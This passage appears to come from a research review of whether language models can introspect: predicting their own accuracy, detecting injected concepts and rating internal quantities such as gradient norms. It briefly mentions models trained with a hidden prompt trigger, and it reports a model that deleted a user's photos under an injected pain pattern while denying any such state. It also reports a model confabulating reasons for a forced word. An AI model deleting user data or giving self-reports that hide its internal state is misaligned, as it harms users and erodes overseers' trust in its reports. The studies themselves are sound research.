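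One response is to measure the behaviour again, train the model on the new measurement and repeat until the report and the behaviour agree. They may never agree, because each round of training can change the behaviour again. Training a model to report its gradients raises the same problem.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, avoided this problem when they trained ten models to predict how likely they were to answer multiple-choice questions correctly. The training adjusted only a small add-on and a *probe*, which turns the model's activations into a single number. The prediction was always about the original model, which the experimenters could recover by removing the add-on. The drawback is that the network making the prediction is no longer quite the model the prediction is about, and it can't answer the questions while the add-on is in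 place.

The models' stated confidence before training had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy, compared with 0.73 for the probe's predictions after training. Part of this gain could come from reading a number off the activations instead of asking the model to state one, so the result doesn't show that the models became that much better at describing themselves.

Yax and colleagues also found that the predictions often followed a different quantity, *output consistency*, which is high when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer:

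consistency = 1 − H / ln M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over them. Suppose a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and each of three others 0.01, including the correct one. Its accuracy on the question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88. On medical questions about new topics, one Qwen model's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It therefore expected to do well on many questions that it reliably got wrong. On arithmetic, where the test questions were closer to the training data, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.99.

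A model trained to report gradient norms could take a similar shortcut by learning to report surprisal. Its ratings would be accurate on texts like those in its training, but inaccurate on texts where surprisal is a poor predictor of gradient norm. A good test would therefore include kinds of text that the training left out.

### How well people predict their own memory

People's judgments of learning, mentioned earlier, are a similar kind of forecast. Psychologists usually measure how well these forecasts rank the items with a coefficient called *gamma*:

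γ = (C − D) / (C + D)

The calculation uses every pair of items in which a person remembered one and forgot the other, except pairs with equal forecasts. C is the number of these pairs in which the remembered item had the higher forecast, and D is the number in which it had the lower one.

Wei and colleagues cite a well-known experiment in which gamma was 0.38 for judgments made right after studying and 0.90 after a short delay. This means that participants gave the remembered item the higher forecast in 69 per cent of pairs without a delay and in 95 per cent with one. A review of research on ageing, *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* (Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), also finds that delayed judgments predict memory more accurately.

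The usual explanation is that a delay lets people test themselves. Just after reading "throne – castle", anyone can recall the second word, so recalling it then is weak evidence that they will remember it next week. Two days later, a person who sees "throne" and can't think of "castle" has good evidence that they have forgotten it. In *When Memory and Metamemory Align* (Hughes and Thomas, 2022), students learned 40 word pairs and made their judgments 48 hours later. The judgments tended to be more accurate when the students could recall more of the words.

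People use some misleading cues to predict what they will remember. They expect to remember words better when the words are in large type or played loudly, though neither makes much difference. Some studies find that text in a hard-to-read font is easier to remember, but people don't predict this. People also underestimate how much repetition helps. In one experiment, performance rose from 55 to 85 per cent over several rounds of study, while people's forecasts rose only from 50 to 65 per cent.

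To look for similar errors in language models, an experimenter could, for example, present the news item once as plain text and once with a bold headline and bullet points. If the model rates the second version higher, but a model trained on it answers questions about the mayor no better than one trained on the plain text, the rating depends on a misleading cue.

The comparison with people is limited, though, because a person who makes a judgment of learning has already studied the item, even if the judgment is immediate. A model that rates a text before training hasn't yet changed its parameters, and it can still read the answers in its prompt. To approximate a delayed judgment, an experimenter would have to train the model on the text, start a new conversation and ask the model to recall the mayor's name before it predicts its later performance. Its predictions might then be accurate, but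 they would be about what it had already learned.

### Whose memory did the language models predict?

Huff and Ulakci (2025), in *Judgments of learning distinguish humans from large language models in predicting memory*, had GPT models predict what *people* would remember. The paper is therefore not evidence that language models fail to predict their own memory. *Metacognition in LLMs*, the survey by Liu and colleagues, incorrectly describes Huff and Ulakci's experiments as tests of whether the models can predict "their own future memory performance".

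The experiment used 45 sentences that tend to mislead readers at first, such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house." Each came after a sentence on either the same topic or a different one. After reading a pair, 78 people rated from 1 to 10 how memorable the second sentence was, and later tried to recognize the sentences they had seen. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o rated the same sentences 100 times each in both contexts.

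The people's ratings predicted which sentences they later recognized, but the models' ratings didn't. This comparison favours the people, because each of them was predicting their own memory. If Bill's sentence reminded someone of an uncle, that person could give it a high rating and later recognize it, but a model couldn't know about the uncle. A fairer comparison would use one person's ratings to predict another person's memory. The prompt also asked how memorable the sentence was without saying for whom.

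### From the result of training to one example's share

A model that could describe everything training had changed might still not know how much any one example contributed. Imagine a model with a single parameter that settles at the average of its training examples. The parameter ends up at 5 whether the examples are 2, 4 and 9 or 5, 5 and 5. Removing the 9 from the first set would lower it to 3, while removing an example from the second set would change nothing. The model could correctly report that its parameter is 5, but it couldn't tell from that number which set it had learned from.

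The second set also shows why contributions don't simply add up. Removing just one 5 doesn't change the result, so each 5 seems worthless, but the three together determine the result. The thousand copies of the pancake recipe are a similar case.

A model would have to compare itself with a version trained on everything else to report how much one training example changed it. Only one of those versions exists after training, and ordinary training keeps no record inside the model of which example caused which change. Betley and colleagues found a related limitation in models they had trained to behave differently when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. The models could sometimes recognize that their behaviour depended on a trigger, but couldn't give an example of one.

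Before training, a model can't tell from a text what else will be in the dataset. For example, a news report about an election doesn't show whether the developer will also train the model on fifty other reports of the same election.

Experimenters can estimate some contributions without asking the model. One of the methods that Ye and colleagues used to build datasets, called logit-linear selection, gives each training example a score:

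ln p(y | s, x) − ln p(y | x)

Here x is a question, y is the answer in the dataset, and s is an instruction telling the model to have a certain trait. The score is high if the instruction makes the answer much more probable, even when the answer never mentions the trait. The method keeps the examples with the highest scores. Ye and colleagues used it to build one dataset for each of their eight behaviours, and four of the datasets had a detectable effect. They used a version for ordinary question-and-answer data, but the method was designed mainly for data that compares two answers.

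The score uses a model's own probabilities to judge single examples, so it comes closer to measuring how much one example contributes to the effect of training than a description of the finished model does. However, the experimenter has to name the trait in advance. To rate how important the news item is for its learning in general, a model would have to consider every way the item might change it.

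## Reports about disturbances placed inside the model

A model can rate the news item accurately just by judging the text well. To rule this out, experimenters can keep the text the same and change the model's activations while it reads. They choose what to change, where and by how much, so the correct answer isn't in the prompt. If the model answers correctly more often than chance, information about its activations must have reached its reply.

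These experiments test only whether a model can put an internal quantity into words. The quantity isn't a gradient, and the model learns nothing from the disturbance. The most relevant experiments are still those in which the model is asked how strong the disturbance was, because a self-rating is also a report of how large something is.

### Concept injection

Lindsey introduced the basic method, *concept injection*, in 2025. To inject "bread", the experimenter first gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer, just before the reply. Subtracting the average activations for other words leaves a list of numbers that represents bread. In a new conversation, the experimenter tells the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into it, then asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. While the model reads the question and writes its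 reply, the experimenter multiplies the list for bread by a chosen strength and adds it to the model's activations at the same layer.

A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded most often, on about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and layer. In 100 trials without an injection, they never claimed to detect one. Anthropic has since replaced both models, so the figure may not hold for current ones.

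To test whether injections simply make a model more likely to say "yes", Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer is "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. The model also did not seem to report a thought just so it could talk about the injected concept, since it still detected 18 per cent of injections when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing.

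Detection didn't rise steadily with injection strength. Opus 4.1 usually denied noticing weak injections, and strong ones took over the reply or turned it into garbled text. After one injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Asking the model whether there was an injection therefore works only within a limited range of strengths, and it doesn't test whether the model can tell a weak injection from a strong one.

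### Which injection was stronger?

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) tested this directly in small open models. They put two sentences in a prompt, injected the same concept into both at different strengths, such as 7 and 3, and asked which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths and asked again. The text was the same both times, so a model that judged only the text would give the same answer twice and score 50 per cent.

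At the best settings and without any training, Gemma-4 models with about 2, 4 and 26 billion parameters scored roughly 85, 90 and 95 per cent on a set of mostly abstract concepts. These are the best scores from many combinations of layer and strength, so they show that the models can compare strengths under favourable conditions. Averages over all settings were much lower. The table gives them for three Llama models, before and after two kinds of fine-tuning:

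| Parameters | Before training | Trained to locate an injection | Trained to locate it and name the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 30.2% | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| 3 billion | 41.6% | 42.5% | 41.6% |
| 8 billion | 44.1% | 48.1% | 46.9% |

Most of these averages are below chance. Because of the swap, a model that always chose the first sentence would score 50 per cent, so an average of 30.2 per cent means that the smallest model often picked the weaker injection. The strength affected its answers, but in the wrong direction. Self-ratings could fail in the same way, so ratings that correlate negatively with gradient norm may still contain information.

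The training taught the models to find which of ten sentences contained an injected concept, and did not cover strength. It raised the smallest model's accuracy on this task from 9.6 to as much as 60.6 per cent, where chance is 10. Hahami and colleagues say that this skill generalized to comparing strengths, but the smallest model's accuracy at that was 52.2 per cent, barely above chance, and the two larger models stayed below chance. Learning to locate a disturbance seems to do little to help a model report its strength.

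The comparisons in the table were also easy, because the stronger injection was always five times as strong as the weaker one. Differences between gradients can be much smaller, as they were in Speck and Shepard's experiment.

### Learning a scale from examples

Models can also learn to rate the strength of an injected concept from examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. In an experiment with five open models, each user message came with an injected concept, and the conversation correctly labeled the strength of each example as "low", "medium" or "high". The model then had to label a new injection. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

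Given enough examples, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-32B scored nearly perfectly. They also gave sensible labels for strengths between those in the examples, which suggests they were tracking a continuous quantity instead of matching three familiar cases. Qwen3-8B and two OLMo models improved less and didn't generalize in this way.

An experimenter could try the same with self-ratings by filling the prompt with texts labelled by their gradient norms. The model might then learn which of its internal signals to report. It might also learn which kinds of text have large gradients, so an observer model would need to see the same examples.

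### Ratings on a numerical scale

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, asked eight models to rate themselves from 0 to 9 on how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were. They compared the ratings with the readings of probes trained to measure these states from the models' activations. They also pushed the activations up or down along each probe's direction while keeping the conversation unchanged. The ratings moved the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so they depended partly on the activations. The average rating differed by 0.9 to 2.1 points between the downward and upward pushes, depending on the state.

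Without a push, however, the ratings were poor measures of the states. The researchers used the probes on the model's last reply, before it had seen the rating question. Even in the combinations where probe and rating were clearly related, the probe explained only 2.0 per cent of the variation in the ratings on average. When they used the probes after the question, the figure rose to 13.6 per cent. The rating question had changed the probes' scores, typically by about three standard deviations, and a question about the length of the reply changed them just as much.

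The ratings weren't specific either. In 23 of the 32 combinations, a rating was related at least as closely to another state's probe as to its own. A rating of happiness might reflect interest, for example.

A self-rating has the same weakness, since the model reads the text before the question. Its ratings could respond to a large change that an experimenter makes inside the model, yet barely reflect the ordinary differences between a recipe and a news item.

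### A general shift towards "yes"

The control that worked for Claude fails in some smaller models. Hahami and colleagues injected concepts into Llama-3.1-8B at 40 combinations of layer and strength and measured how much each injection shifted the model towards "yes" over "no". The shift was almost identical whether they asked about an injected thought or asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, with a correlation of 0.999, so the model's "yes" gave no detectable information about the injection. Comparing two sentences avoids this problem because neither answer is "yes".

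Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. They found that injections caused little general shift towards answering "yes", but did make Qwen agree with odd claims in similar prompts. At one setting, it reported the feeling of having hands 29 per cent of the time. It also agreed 16.3 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

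At many injection layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injected thought in another model as in itself. At a few layers, though, it reported its own injections more often than it affirmed any of the false claims. Some of the detection at those layers seems to be real, but an experimenter who tested only one layer could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

### Detection without content

The models often detected an injection without correctly identifying the injected concept. Qwen detected up to 53.9 per cent of injections, depending on the layer and counting only coherent replies, but named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple".

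Lederman and Mahowald also stopped the injection just before the reply. Qwen detected nearly as many injections as before, but it mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was at a later layer. Correct guesses also tended to come later in a reply than wrong ones. The researchers conclude that the model detects that something is unusual, and gets the concept right mainly because the continuing injection makes the word for that concept more probable.

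This is a smaller problem for self-ratings, because a model can give a rating from 1 to 10 by judging the size of an effect without identifying its content. But these experiments asked whether something was unusual, not how unusual it was, and a self-rating depends on the degree.

### How an injection changes the answer

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues looked for such a graded signal inside Gemma3-27B. They found *gate features*, which make the answer "no" more likely and are often most active when there is no injection. Features in earlier layers become more active as an injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gate features. Removing the effect of these earlier features roughly doubled the activity of the main gate feature.

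The main gate's activity had a correlation of −0.85 with the strength of the injection, but only −0.23 with whether Gemma reported it. Gemma's yes-or-no answers therefore only weakly reflected an internal quantity that followed strength quite closely. This is encouraging for the idea that models could report magnitude, although the researchers never asked Gemma how strong an injection was.

Their results also count against the idea that certain concepts simply push the model towards answering "yes". If that were the whole explanation, injecting "bread minus justice" and "justice minus bread" should have opposite effects. But in 23.3 per cent of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported an injection for both versions. It made no false reports in the standard test without injections.

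Macar and colleagues also trained a single list of numbers to add to the model's activations. Adding it raised the detection rate by 75 percentage points for concepts outside the training set, again without false reports.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, tested whether models notice only the size of a disturbance. They injected a concept at one of ten tokens and asked the model which one. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't get clues from its own writing. Llama-3.1-8B was right 44 per cent of the time, Qwen3-4B 54 per cent and Gemma-3-12B 66 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. With random patterns of the same size, accuracy stayed below chance, though it should have been as high as with concepts if the models noticed only size. The concepts were the ones the models had located best in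 earlier trials, so the accuracies are higher than for typical concepts.

Lindsey also found that Opus 4.1 had more trouble detecting random patterns than concepts. A strength of 2 was enough for it to detect concepts, but it detected no random patterns until they were as large as a concept injected at strength 8, and even then it reported only 9 in 100.

These controls strengthen the case that the reports depend on more than crude damage to the model. But they also make the results harder to apply to self-ratings, because neither the size of a gradient nor the size of a surprise has a meaning like that of "bread". A model that is good at noticing misplaced concepts may still be bad at judging these quantities.

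### Information that doesn't reach the answer

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed OLMo 3 32B's processing of one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. To compare the model's answers with what an experimenter can read from its activations, they also trained a linear probe to identify the disturbed sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt.

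Early in the model's training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time and the model 11.1 per cent, which is chance. In the released base model, before any training as a chatbot, the probe was right 99.1 per cent of the time and the model 89.6 per cent. The model contained the information long before it could report it. Even before training, when the parameters were random, the probe was right 37.2 per cent of the time.

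Rubin and colleagues argue that finding a disturbed sentence may therefore be easy and not require a broad ability to inspect one's own computation. The model's accuracy also depended heavily on which layer was disturbed, falling from 89.6 per cent at the first layer to 37.7 per cent at the seventh.

Half of these disturbances were random patterns, so an overall accuracy of 89.6 per cent means the model located at least 79 per cent of the random ones. This contrasts sharply with the results of Zou and colleagues. One likely reason is that the disturbances here were four times the size of a typical activation and covered a whole sentence instead of a single token. Large enough disturbances may be easy to locate whether or not they have a meaning.

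*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* altered parts of a model's computation, for example by scaling or replacing activations, and compared the model's reports with those from trials where nothing had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of trials in two models, the reports had an AUC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. The information was present here too, since a linear probe detected the change with 95.8 per cent accuracy in the Qwen model and 75.0 per cent in the Mistral model.

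These results don't contradict the success with Claude, because the models had at most 15 billion parameters and most were tested with only one strength of disturbance at one layer. The tests also didn't use concepts selected for how well models detect them. The Qwen model that always answered that nothing had changed had an average confidence of 0.86 when that answer was correct and 0.62 when it was wrong.

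A disturbance can change a model's decisions without appearing in its reports. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injected a pattern that represents pain into three models from the Qwen and Llama families. The largest, Qwen2.5-32B, never named pain in 2,880 trials. But when it had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials, compared with 16 to 29 per cent with a pattern for sadness. A probe could distinguish the pain and sadness patterns almost perfectly. After fine-tuning on some tasks, the two smaller models named the injected state correctly on every new task.

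If a model's self-ratings don't match its gradient norms, the model may lack the information, or it may have the information but fail to report it. An experimenter could help settle which by training a probe to predict gradient norm from the model's activations at the end of each text. If the probe predicts gradient norm well but the ratings don't, training the model to report it might help. The probe, too, would have to outperform a classifier given only the text.

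### From an injected pattern to an unexpected word

Every disturbance in these experiments is artificial. Ordinary reading doesn't add a pattern four times the size of a typical activation. Singh and colleagues also found that models can't reliably tell a change in their activations from a change in their input. None of the researchers asked a model about a gradient, which is what Africa proposes to do.

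Another of Lindsey's experiments tests something closer to ordinary surprise. The experimenter gave the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced it to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. To judge this, it had to estimate how likely it was to say "bread", which is close to estimating the word's surprisal.

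When Lindsey injected "bread" into the activations for the original sentence, the model more often claimed that it had meant to say the word, and sometimes invented a reason. Injecting an unrelated word had less effect, and injecting "bread" after the forced reply didn't produce a similar change. The model's judgment of whether the word was expected therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text. This is part of what a model would need to sense its own surprise, but here the model gave only a yes-or-no answer about a single word in its own reply.
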